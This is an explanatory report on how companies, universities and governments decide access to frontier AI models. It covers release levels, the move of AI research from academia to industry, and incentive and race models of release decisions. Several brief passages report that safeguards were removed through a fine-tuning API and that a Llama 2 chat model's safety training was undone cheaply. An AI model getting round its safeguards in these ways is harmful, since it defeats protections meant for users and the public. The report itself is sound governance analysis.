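# Companies, universities and access to frontier AI: who decides, and how incentives shape releases

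## What controlling access to a frontier model involves

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 the best known are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models. A company's release decision covers whether to make a new model available outside the company, when, to whom and with what safeguards. Safeguards are technical limits on what the model will help with, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Universities led AI research until about 2010, but academics who study frontier models today mostly do so on terms that a company has set.

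Decisions about who gets access matter more as models become good at tasks with an obvious harmful use. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) reported that AI companies were deciding who could use the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities, and that security firms, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure were scrambling to get access. Axios also saw two motives for selective access, which kept hacking tools away from attackers and gave Anthropic and OpenAI a way to earn money from stronger models while they considered selling shares to the public. Much of the argument over access is about how far outsiders should trust a company's decision when it serves both safety and revenue.

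### Building, holding and setting the rules

Building a model, holding its weights and setting the rules for its use are three separate powers, though people who ask whether AI companies have too much power over access often treat them as one.

Building a frontier model takes data, skilled staff and compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a set of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. These are stored in files, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Separate rules set who may send the model requests, for what purposes, and with which safeguards switched on.

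OpenAI and Anthropic each have all three powers over their main models, though the technology doesn't require one company to hold them all. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, so anyone can have a copy. It attaches licence conditions, but it can't cut off access for anyone who ignores them. In 2022, Stability AI, which developed the image generator Stable Diffusion, planned to keep the weights private at first and let people use the model over the internet. The weights leaked after twelve days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). Theft would also put weights outside a developer's control, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of it as of December 2025.

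Someone other than a model's developer can also set the rules for its use. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, imagined a central repository where developers would deposit models and an expert body would decide how people may use each one. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want public bodies such as national AI safety institutes to sort models into three tiers based on their capability, autonomy, purpose and safety record, and the stakes of the field they are used in. Only vetted organizations could use models in the top tier.

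The company that built a model usually knows it best, which is a good reason to consult the company about the rules but a weaker reason to let it write them alone. Solaiman thinks developers are the most likely to understand their own systems, but that one organization rarely has the range of expertise needed to foresee a system's effects on the world.

### The ladder of access

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger and colleagues, 2023) calls the choice between open and closed models a false dichotomy. Solaiman distinguishes six levels of access, and Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven. Five levels are enough to follow most of the disputes.

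At the most closed level of access, only the developer's own staff use the model. Outsiders may not know it exists, while the developer can in principle see every use and stop any of them. Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher started at this level, and the public knew them through what the companies chose to show. Solaiman points out that such samples reveal little. If a developer publishes only pictures of animals and human silhouettes, for example, outsiders don't learn how the system depicts people.

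Under gated access, the developer approves particular people or organizations and turns the rest away. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws with little human help, in this way. Anthropic chose the organizations that could use it, and outside researchers had to use public models, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of the programme. A developer that runs gated access on its own servers knows who its users are, can monitor what they do, and can revoke their access. It has less control over an approved user who shares a password or a screen. Its control is weaker still if it hands over the weights, because researchers pass files to colleagues. Solaiman considers gated downloads an unreliable technical barrier, but still an obstacle worth having.

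The third step is access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers and get answers back. Customers can build products on the model and sometimes fine-tune it by training it further on their own examples. The developer keeps the weights and can record requests, limit their number, refuse some uses, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. When OpenAI offered its GPT-3 models this way, it allowed uses such as extracting keywords, banned others such as spam, and judged sensitive ones, such as writing social media posts, case by case.

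Shevlane calls this kind of arrangement structured access. He observes that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use without owning a copy. A developer that can only publish or withhold the information has no good option in between. Microsoft researchers faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could get nothing from the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can instead allow some uses and refuse others.

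The control is imperfect. People word their requests to get past safeguards, and Toh and Jain cite a study in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning API, although the provider can detect such an attack and revoke access. The control also disadvantages customers, who usually cannot inspect the model's inner workings and whose work depends on a model the developer can change or withdraw.

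The fourth step is to release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, and it removes most of the developer's controls. Users can run the model on their own machines, fine-tune it, merge it with other models and pass on the result. The developer can no longer monitor or rate-limit downloaded copies, revoke access to them, update their safeguards or shut them down. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which according to Bengio and colleagues is a real barrier to many casual misusers, but copies survive elsewhere.

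Built-in refusals do not hold up well either. Toh and Jain cite a team that undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of compute. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. Bengio and colleagues report that it can prevent malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that it does not help much if the user supplies the missing information when using the model.

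Open weights are valuable to researchers because the developer no longer controls how the model is used. A scientist with a local copy can study the model's internals, keep patient records inside the hospital, and rerun an experiment on the identical version years later, whatever the developer thinks of the results. But she needs hardware that can run the model. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Beyond Release* that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, even at reduced numerical precision, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips. At about $25,000 each, these come to $200,000 before the cost of servers. Renting hardware lowers the upfront cost, but a university group that can afford neither option cannot run the model, even though it is allowed to.

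At the most open level, the developer publishes the training data and code along with the weights. Users can then trace a bias to its source in the data, check claims about how the developer trained the model, and repeat the training with changes. Well-known examples are BLOOM, which more than a thousand researchers built in the BigScience project, and GPT-J, from the EleutherAI collective. The developer has no more control than it would after releasing the weights alone, and rivals can also see how it trained the model. People often call both full releases and weights-only releases "open source", which hides the difference. Most publicly released models come without their training data and code, and Llama's licence also restricts what users may do.

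In a staged release, developers make a model available in steps, to more users or in larger versions, while watching for harm. The Chinese company Z.AI did this with its GLM-5.3 model in 2026. Vetted security partners tested it first, broader access and an API followed, and the weights came last, after safety evaluations. This account comes from Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI. The company could have stopped or gone back at any point before it released the weights, but it could not withdraw them afterward.

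### Companies, academic institutions and governments

Frontier AI companies make money by selling models or products built on them. Wider access usually brings in more customers, but a disaster would damage the company's reputation and might lead to a lawsuit, so companies have reasons both to widen access and to limit it. They commonly publish a system card with a release, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Outsiders often first learn about a closed model from this document, and sometimes it is their only source.

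An academic institution here means a university or a non-profit research institute whose staff publish and do not depend on selling models for their income. In most disputes over frontier models, it is the party requesting access. When it builds its own model, it faces the same release decision as a company, but with different rewards. Companies and academic institutions are not always clearly separate. Z.AI, for example, grew out of technology transfer from Tsinghua University.

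Governments both regulate and use models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes a recent US executive order under which the government would get a nominally "voluntary" preview of models above a classified threshold, before any other partner. RUSI interprets this as part of a shift in the question of access from open politics to national security. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) adds that governments rely on companies they regulate to run their own operations. A government that decides who gets a model therefore also has a stake in the decision.

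### What a responsible access policy would contain

*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides an access decision into three parts: which aspect of the model to share (weights, code, training data, outputs), what kind of access to allow (querying, inspecting, fine-tuning, modifying), and which group to give it to. For the same model, a company could offer the public a chat window, let trusted researchers fine-tune it, and give a government safety institute the weights.

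In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) call on each developer to publish a "responsible access policy". Before offering a new style of access, the developer would test what the model can do with it, since fine-tuning may bring out abilities that a chat window does not. It would assess categories of user by their skill, time, resources and goals. It would also commit in advance to the conditions for granting or withdrawing a group's access, and publish enough information for outsiders to contest the decision. If the evidence was unclear, it could first offer the model through a closely monitored API for a sustained period.

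They proposed this because they found the existing procedures "ad hoc, opaque, and lacking in empirical substantiation". OpenAI's safety framework, for example, mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for trust. Their evidence comes mainly from companies' published documents and statements, so it supports "opaque" better than "ad hoc". A company may have had a careful procedure without outsiders knowing about it.

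Developers now have to explain more about their decisions on access. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve companies and finds that they share elements such as access measures and conditions for halting a deployment. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to basing release decisions on whether they judge the systemic risks acceptable. The code's examples of mitigations include phasing in access, starting with registered API users, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. In California, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to publish how they review their risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively inside the company.

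Newer proposals are also more specific about open weights. Tse and colleagues sort models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release, and a red zone in which the developer suspends release. They propose that developers test for the most harmful capabilities a skilled team could extract from the weights by fine-tuning, and compare these with what people can already do using other tools. This comparison gives the marginal risk, which is the harm that the release itself adds. Bengio and colleagues warn that the risk from a series of releases can add up to a lot even when each release adds little.

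How developers choose between applicants has changed much less. In autumn 2026, Toh and Jain still found that company frameworks and regulations set out what developers must do as capability rises, but little about who may then have access to that capability. A developer can fully follow its published framework and still choose its approved users by criteria that nobody outside the company has seen.

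### Five questions for a release decision

Anyone can put the same questions to a release decision, whether a company, a university or a government made it.

- Who decided? Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for a named person, because an organization as a whole is hard to hold to account afterwards. Often the public knows only which body had the final say.
- What did they stand to gain? The gain may be revenue, publications, prestige or a military advantage. It does not show that the stated reason is false, but it is a reason to check that reason harder.
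- What reason did they give, and what evidence did they publish for it? A real danger may still justify a narrower restriction than the one they chose.
- Who was left out? This covers people who wanted to use the model and people who had to live with its effects without a say.
- Could anyone correct the decision? For Rosenbacke and colleagues, control means that somebody can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or reverse it in time. Publishing weights fails that test once people have copies. Withholding a model looks safer, since the developer can always release it later, but a software maker that attackers hit in the meantime does not get those months back.

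## How AI research moved from universities to companies

Most counts of who builds the leading AI models start from a list of "notable" models that the research group Epoch AI keeps. Epoch adds a model if it advanced the state of the art, has historical significance or attracts many citations. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, 95 models from 2025 made the list. Companies built 87 of them, or 91.6%. Companies and universities jointly built five, other organizations built two, and universities on their own built one. In 2024 Epoch found no notable model from academia at all, as Allen and Taufer (2026) note in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*

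Epoch's staff choose the models by hand, and Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census. It also favors companies, which makes it a poor guide to who does AI research, though a good one to who builds the strongest models. OpenAI alone had 19 entries in 2025, and a company that releases a record-setting version every few months can get an entry each time. A university that invents a better training method gets no entry unless it also builds a leading model with it.

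Other measures show the same shift at different speeds. The first row below comes from *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024), which looks at the quarter of 650 notable models that used the most compute for their time. The other rows come from a broader comparison, *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, Science, 2023), as Brookings restates it in *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*.

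| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Academic share of the most compute-heavy models | about 65% (early 2010s) | about 10% (early 2020s) |
| Industry share of the biggest models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Benchmarks on which industry, alone or with a university, had the best model | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |
| New AI PhDs who went to industry | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
| Papers at top AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |

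Companies replaced universities as the main builders of the largest AI models in about a decade, but most conference papers in 2020 still had no industry co-author. Companies' lead is widest in general-purpose models, the subject of this report. Besiroglu and colleagues counted 23 models from 2022 with more than a billion parameters (individual weights). Companies built 16 of them alone, and academic institutions built one alone.

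### The cost of compute

Until 2012 most AI researchers used the same general-purpose processors, so they competed mainly on ideas. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) dates the change to that year's ImageNet contest, in which programs competed to recognize images. The winners used deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers, and ran it on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that had mostly been used for video games. Their success quickly made deep learning popular, and a group with more chips could now get better results from the same idea.

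The compute used to train a model has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to Besiroglu and colleagues, while Moore's law implies a doubling every two years. Academic budgets could not keep up. Ahmed and Wahed cite an estimate of $35 million for training AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The entire annual budget of Carnegie Mellon University's robotics lab, the largest in the world, was $90 million. Governments did not make up the difference. US federal agencies put about $1.5 billion into AI in 2021, roughly what Google had spent on DeepMind alone in 2019.

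The biggest academically led self-supervised model (one that learns from unlabelled data) that Besiroglu and colleagues found was ProtT5-XXL, a protein model. Its developers had access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory but used less than 1% of the compute behind the largest company model. The gap between universities and companies may be smaller in China, where state-sponsored labs give researchers unusually generous funding and hardware.

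Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days*, the best-known source of figures on everyday academic hardware. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Most (85%) had no budget for renting cloud computing. Buying is cheaper than renting for steady use, since a machine with eight A100s, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, cost under $200,000, while reserving such a machine from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000.

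The survey's 50 respondents answered a call on Twitter, on Slack or by word of mouth, and most were PhD students, so they are not a representative sample. Allen and Taufer still relied on the survey in November 2026, and an earlier one suggests the same. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), which covered people who work on language processing in universities and companies, 87.8% of respondents had access to only 9.7% of the GPUs.

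### A frontier training run on academic hardware

A rough calculation shows how far four GPUs are from the frontier. Around 2024, xAI was training its latest Grok model on 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's best chips at the time, according to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*. The AI Index reports that leading models have trained for more than 100 days. A run that used 100,000 H100s for 100 days would take 10 million H100-days.

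Academics more often have A100 GPUs than H100s. In tests by Khandelwal and colleagues, four H100s took 8 days to train Pythia-1B, a small, one-billion-parameter language model, and four A100s took 18, so each H100 did the work of about 2.25 A100s. Harvard's purchase of 384 H100s in 2023 was one of the largest academic purchases.

| Hardware | Time for the same run |
|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 100 days |
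| Harvard's 384 H100s | about 71 years |
| Four H100s | about 6,800 years |
| Four A100s | about 15,400 years |

The assumption that xAI used every chip for 100 days could be off several-fold without changing the conclusion. The table also overstates what the small machines can do, because the model would not fit in their memory. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2,000 gigabytes, and four A100s hold 320. The gap has probably grown since, as Allen and Taufer put the doubling time for notable models' training compute at roughly five months.

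Four GPUs are still enough for real experiments on small models. Pythia-1B's developers trained it on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that they could repeat the training in 72 GPU-days with newer hardware and better settings. Pythia-6.9B, about seven times larger, would take four A100s 170 days, longer than almost any academic can keep them. Only 17% of the survey's respondents trained even models under a billion parameters from scratch. Most fine-tuned or ran existing models, or trained small ones.

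For *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed US AI researchers about the inputs and obstacles in their projects, and the answers contradicted the popular view that compute is the main barrier. This may be partly because the survey asked about projects researchers already had. A researcher with four GPUs picks questions that four GPUs can answer, and may then report no shortage. Khandelwal and colleagues observe that academic groups often give up controlled training experiments because their compute is limited.

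The evidence on whether more compute makes research more influential is also mixed. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) finds that greater total computing speed is linked to more citations, but that the number of GPUs is only modestly linked to them. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) finds that more compute does not guarantee greater influence for papers at leading language-processing conferences. Both findings are correlations, and a strong group may attract both chips and citations. Neither is much evidence about frontier models, because a group without enough compute has no model to publish on.

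### Who gained when deep learning took off

Ahmed and Wahed tried to establish cause using 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, some on AI and others on subjects such as software engineering. They treated the 2012 ImageNet result as a natural experiment. Almost nobody had expected it, so research organizations had not adjusted to it in advance.

They used a method called generalized synthetic control to estimate what would have happened at the AI conferences without deep learning. The estimate is based on conferences that deep learning had barely affected and on the AI conferences' own record before 2012. The difference between this estimate and what actually happened is the estimated effect of deep learning.

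Large technology companies published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than predicted. This was a big change, since they averaged only 23 papers a year per computer science conference. Universities ranked 1 to 50 in the world gained 40 papers, often by writing papers with these companies. Those ranked 201 to 300 lost 14, and those ranked 301 to 500 lost 5.

This is good evidence that the rise of deep learning changed who published, provided that nothing else made AI conferences diverge from the rest of computer science after 2012. It is weaker evidence that compute was the reason. To support that claim, Ahmed and Wahed compared the words in the papers and found that large companies wrote more about deep learning than either elite or non-elite universities. But companies also had new products to build with deep learning, and might have published more even if chips had been cheap.

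Recent budgets suggest that the gap between richer and poorer universities is still widening. Allen and Taufer report that between the two latest yearly surveys, research spending at the 90th percentile of US computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles hardly changed. The National Science Foundation, a main source of grants, funded 19% of proposals in fiscal 2025, down from 26% a year earlier. A professor at a less wealthy university who wants to study a large model is now less likely to get a grant and usually has fewer chips to use without one.

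### Professors and new PhDs

Companies attracted researchers with hardware and pay. Stanford HAI compares an average of $113,000 a year for US computer science professors with $335,000 for AI research scientists at companies such as Meta. The first figure covers professors in every area of computing and the second is total compensation, so the gap may be smaller for an AI specialist, or much larger for a leading researcher. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), a study of AI researchers' careers, found that deep learning researchers were much more likely than others to move to industry, and that companies tended to recruit the most influential researchers.

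The share of new AI PhDs who went to industry more than tripled between 2004 and 2020, to nearly 70%. The trend since then is less clear. The Computing Research Association (CRA) found that industry took 60.4% of new US computing PhDs with known jobs in 2020 and 61.4% in 2025. These figures show no large shift from academia to industry across computing as a whole, but they don't show whether the AI share has stayed near 70%.

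Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, searched LinkedIn profiles and found 211 tenured or tenure-track AI faculty who left North American universities, fully or partly, between 2004 and 2018. Departures rose from one in 2004 to 40 in each of 2017 and 2018. The true total is probably higher, because a check at four universities showed that the profiles covered about 71% of AI professors.

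Of the 211 AI professors who left their universities, 149 joined companies and 62 founded their own. Google and DeepMind together hired 22, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12. Carnegie Mellon lost 16 tenured professors. About a third of those who left kept a university post, so "brain drain" overstates some of these moves. But those who left accounted for a growing share of the citations of their university's AI professors, rising from about 5% around 2005 to 2011 to almost 19% by 2018.

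To study how professors' departures affected students, Gofman and Jin compared universities over time, controlling for fixed differences between universities and for changes that affected all of them in a given year. When a university lost unusually many tenured AI professors (one standard deviation more) four to six years before a class graduated, nearly 5% fewer of its graduates founded AI startups. Those who did raised 20% less early funding, a difference of about $1.66 million.

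Several checks support a causal reading. Losing AI professors had no such effect on graduates' other software and internet startups, so a general decline at the university is an unlikely explanation. A weak local economy does not explain the result either, since 87% of the founders set up in a different city. The universities also continued to attract PhD students with prestigious AI fellowships. Gofman and Jin conclude that students learned less about AI because the professors had left.

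The timing fits their explanation only partly. Departures one to three years before students graduated had no significant effect. They argue that these students had already had time to learn from the professors, which is more plausible for a PhD than for a two-year master's degree. They also tested nine versions of their measure, so chance may explain some of the pattern. Startups are only one outcome, and the study does not show how much the departures harmed university research, or how much the professors achieved in their new jobs that they could not have achieved at a university.

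### Private data and engineers

Companies also have data that universities cannot get. Brookings gives the example of WhatsApp, whose users sent about 100 billion messages a day in 2020. Holding this much data doesn't show that private data made companies' models better. Developers of language models also train on huge amounts of public web text, which universities can collect too. Private data is probably the clearest advantage in products such as search and recommendation, where users' behaviour is the training data.

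The shortage of engineers has had less attention, but it affects every large project. A big training run splits a model across thousands of chips, and engineers have to write the software for this and step in when chips fail. Besiroglu and colleagues note that companies have dedicated staff for this work, while individual students or small teams do most PhD research. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 41% of respondents could not connect several machines for one job.

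Engineering knowledge can greatly reduce the time needed to train a model. On standard settings, four A100 GPUs would have needed 41 days to train Pythia-1B. Researchers cut this to 18 days on the same chips by trying combinations of known techniques for saving time and memory. A university that received free GPUs but no engineers could easily waste half of their capacity.

### What academics study and contribute

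Academics have become scarcer in the topics that need the most compute. Besiroglu and colleagues counted words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021, across 25 areas of machine learning. Where such words were 10% more common, the share of papers from purely academic teams was 1.73% lower, or 2.76% lower in language modelling.

This is a correlation, and it could have more than one cause. High costs may have pushed academics out. Companies may also have moved into profitable topics that need a lot of compute while academics looked for newer questions, a possibility that Besiroglu and colleagues mention. The hardware gap is clearer. In their data on 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, a leading venue for machine learning, teams with industry members reported hardware about five times as powerful as academic teams did.

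Another worry is that the whole field has narrowed. Brookings cites work by Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, who found that company researchers specialize in deep learning methods that need large amounts of data and compute, and pay less attention to social and ethical consequences and to uses in health. This does not prove that companies caused a harmful narrowing, because deep learning worked better than the alternatives on many problems and researchers would have moved towards it anyway.

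CLIP, a 2021 model that links images and text, is a more concrete example of what the field loses when few groups can repeat an expensive experiment. Researchers at first credited much of its success to its contrastive loss, a training objective that rewards the model for matching each image to its caption. More controlled experiments later showed that the loss mattered less than they had thought. Khandelwal and colleagues note that this correction took three years, during which others built on the wrong explanation. They think academic labs are ideal for such follow-up studies, if the labs can afford them.

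Academics still write most AI research papers. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) collected papers from the AI category of arXiv, a website where researchers post work before peer review. The number of papers grew from 12,520 in 2021 to 44,832 in 2025. Among the 2025 papers whose authors' employers they could identify, about 65% came from academia alone, 9% from industry alone and 26% from both. In 2021 the shares were 62%, 9% and 30%. More than a third of the 2025 papers had no clear affiliation, but most of those in a hand-checked sample were also academic. The shift to companies has therefore been in who builds the leading models, while academic research has kept growing.

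Maganur and Kejriwal also tested whether academic and industry researchers write papers together as often as chance would predict. Their index divides the actual share of papers with authors from both groups by the share that random teams would produce. If 80% of authors worked in academia and 20% in industry, for example, the probability that a random team of four included both would be 1 − 0.8⁴ − 0.2⁴, or about 59%. An actual share of 26% would give an index of 0.44. The real index stayed well below 1 in every major subfield they examined.

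They read this as a continuing divide between institutions. But people mostly write papers with colleagues at their own workplace, so almost any field with two kinds of employer would score below 1. The index has no comparison with a cheaper field, so it provides little evidence about whether the cost of AI research keeps the groups apart.

*Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) compared the papers and code of academic, industry and mixed teams. Mixed teams chose questions and working practices closer to those of companies, and both their papers and their code were more successful. It is uncertain whether the company partner causes that success, because companies may choose the most promising academics.

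Academics also train people whom companies hire, and they provide much of the outside criticism. The departments that the Computing Research Association has followed since 2020 awarded a record 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025, and companies hire most of the graduates. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, were able to show that commercial facial-recognition systems had gender and racial biases because they could test the systems.

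More and more academic work depends on access of this kind. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers that studied or used models in the BERT family more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) traced the use of general-purpose and other reusable AI models through half a million papers in other sciences, and found that 78% of the models scientists have adopted since 2019 were open-weight.

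Those models are also well behind the frontier. In 2015 the average model scientists used was 5.4 times larger than the average new model, but by 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times larger than the average one in use. Papers that used larger models appeared in more prominent journals and attracted more citations, though better-funded teams may account for some of that. Scientists have begun to use closed models, many of which are very large. Their use of closed models grew by 423% a year from 2020 through 2023, compared with 24% for open ones.

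## What companies and academics gain and lose from a release

A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model earns little from it until outsiders can use it, and an academic gets no credit for a discovery until she publishes it. So both have reasons to release early, and if something goes wrong, other people usually suffer most of the harm.

### What a company gains and loses

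Revenue is the most obvious gain, and it depends on timing because customers who have built their products on one company's model may not switch when a rival catches up. A strong release also helps a company raise money. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that investors, journalists and the public use published test results to judge which models are most useful, so companies have good reason to publish high scores.

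A release can also help competitors and people who want to sue. Rivals can learn from a technical paper how a company trained its model. A list of training data may show authors that the company used their work, and Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. Wan and colleagues add that reporting a model's risks could make lawsuits from harmed customers more likely. A dangerous release can hurt a company's reputation, but so can a long delay that makes it look behind. The section on GPT-6.1 Astra covers a company that held back a finished model.

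Companies tend to give away what supports their business and keep control of what they sell. Meta earns its money from advertising, so publishing Llama's weights cost it few sales. Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models and sells cloud computing, which many users need to run them. Anthropic sells access to Claude and keeps the weights private, but it gave away the Model Context Protocol. This standard for connecting models to other software makes Claude more useful. Companies may therefore publish weights without caring much about openness in general, or withhold them more to protect sales than to prevent misuse.

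*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that companies can make their work look transparent and unbiased by applying open science only where it suits them. It advises journal editors to take particular care when company scientists could have seen the results first, because they could have quietly changed or dropped a project that was going badly for the company.

### What an academic gains and loses

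Academics compete to be first. Universities and funders still rely heavily on publications and citations when they judge researchers, as Houssard notes, though some have tried to give credit for other work. In AI, academics often treat code as a way to get a paper published. Studies in many fields have found that the code academics share is mostly badly maintained and often doesn't run. Academics therefore have a stronger reason to publish findings quickly than to release models or programs that other people can use.

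Publishing weights, data and working code lets other scientists reproduce a result, which can bring citations. It also lets them find mistakes or write the follow-up paper before the original team does. An academic who studies a company's model through an API can't promise that others will be able to repeat her work.

Academics have little revenue to lose from a release and are less attractive targets for lawsuits than companies. But they may depend on a company for money, data or access. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) reports that academic partnerships with AI companies typically come with tight limits on access and require the company's approval before publication. These terms give academics a reason to avoid findings that would embarrass the company.

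### A rule for a single decider

A simple rule combines these gains and losses. A decider who cares only about its own interests releases a model now when

g > s × p × H

Here g is what the decider gains by releasing now instead of waiting, and p is the added chance that the release leads to serious harm. H is the damage if that happens, and s is the share of the damage that the decider bears, for example through lawsuits or lost customers.

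In an invented example, a company gains $2 billion by releasing a model now. The release adds a 1% chance of $500 billion in damage, of which the company would bear 10%. The company's expected cost is 10% × 1% × $500 billion, or $0.5 billion, so it releases the model. The expected cost to society, including the company, is 1% × $500 billion, or $5 billion. If society's total gain, including the company's $2 billion, is only $3 billion, the release makes society $2 billion worse off on average.

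With these numbers, the company would release at any risk below 4%, but a release benefits society only if the risk is below 0.6%. The company is too willing to release because it gets two thirds of the gain but bears only a tenth of the harm. Making it liable for two thirds of the harm would lower its threshold to 0.6%.

The rule can also make a company too cautious. Suppose a model would bring society $20 billion, mostly through medical research, but earn the company only $0.3 billion. With the same risk, the company's expected cost of $0.5 billion exceeds its gain, so it withholds a model that would have left society $15 billion better off. Officials who decide on releases face a similar problem if the public would blame them for a disaster but give them little credit for the benefits.

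A researcher gains mainly credit. Suppose that being first is worth $200,000 to her in future pay and grants, and that a disaster would cost her a job and reputation worth $2 million. The risk and the damage stay the same.

| Invented example | Company | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Own gain from releasing now | $2 billion | $200,000 |
| Own loss if the harm happens | $50 billion | $2 million |
| Own expected cost at a 1% risk | $0.5 billion | $20,000 |
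| Society's expected cost at a 1% risk | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Highest risk at which it pays to release | 4% | 10% |

A completely selfish researcher would accept a higher risk than the company, even though she gains far less, because she has so little to lose compared with the damage. In this example, her own net gain is $180,000, while other people lose $2 billion on average, so she would hold back if she gave their interests even a ten-thousandth of the weight she gives her own. The company's net gain is $1.5 billion and other people's net loss is $3.5 billion, so it would hold back only if it gave their interests at least 43% of the weight it gives its own.

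The hardest number to estimate in advance is p, and the company that profits from a release usually makes the estimate. The estimate also depends on rivals, because a release adds little risk if another company is about to release an equally dangerous model. Several companies may therefore each release a model because they expect the others to.

### How a race reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this kind of competition, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning AI succeeds with a probability equal to its team's safety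 level and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

The simplest case has n teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, and all choose the same safety level S. If one team lowers its level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth S × e to it, so it gains ε × S × e/μ. It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

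S = μ / (e × n)

or at total safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, and with μ and e both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero.

Knowing more about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when μ = 2 and e = 1.

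| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to stay in the race. A leader that knows a rival is close behind can't take many precautions without risking its lead. But when enmity and μ are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

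The model's least realistic assumption about AI companies is that the first to finish wins everything. Companies have been releasing competing AI systems for years, and one that delays by a month loses some customers, not the whole market. The model's percentages are therefore not forecasts, but it is useful for seeing what makes a race more or less dangerous. For example, each team in the model would bear the full harm of a disaster but still cuts safety, because losing to a rival also hurts. So making companies pay for all the harm they cause might not be enough to stop a race.

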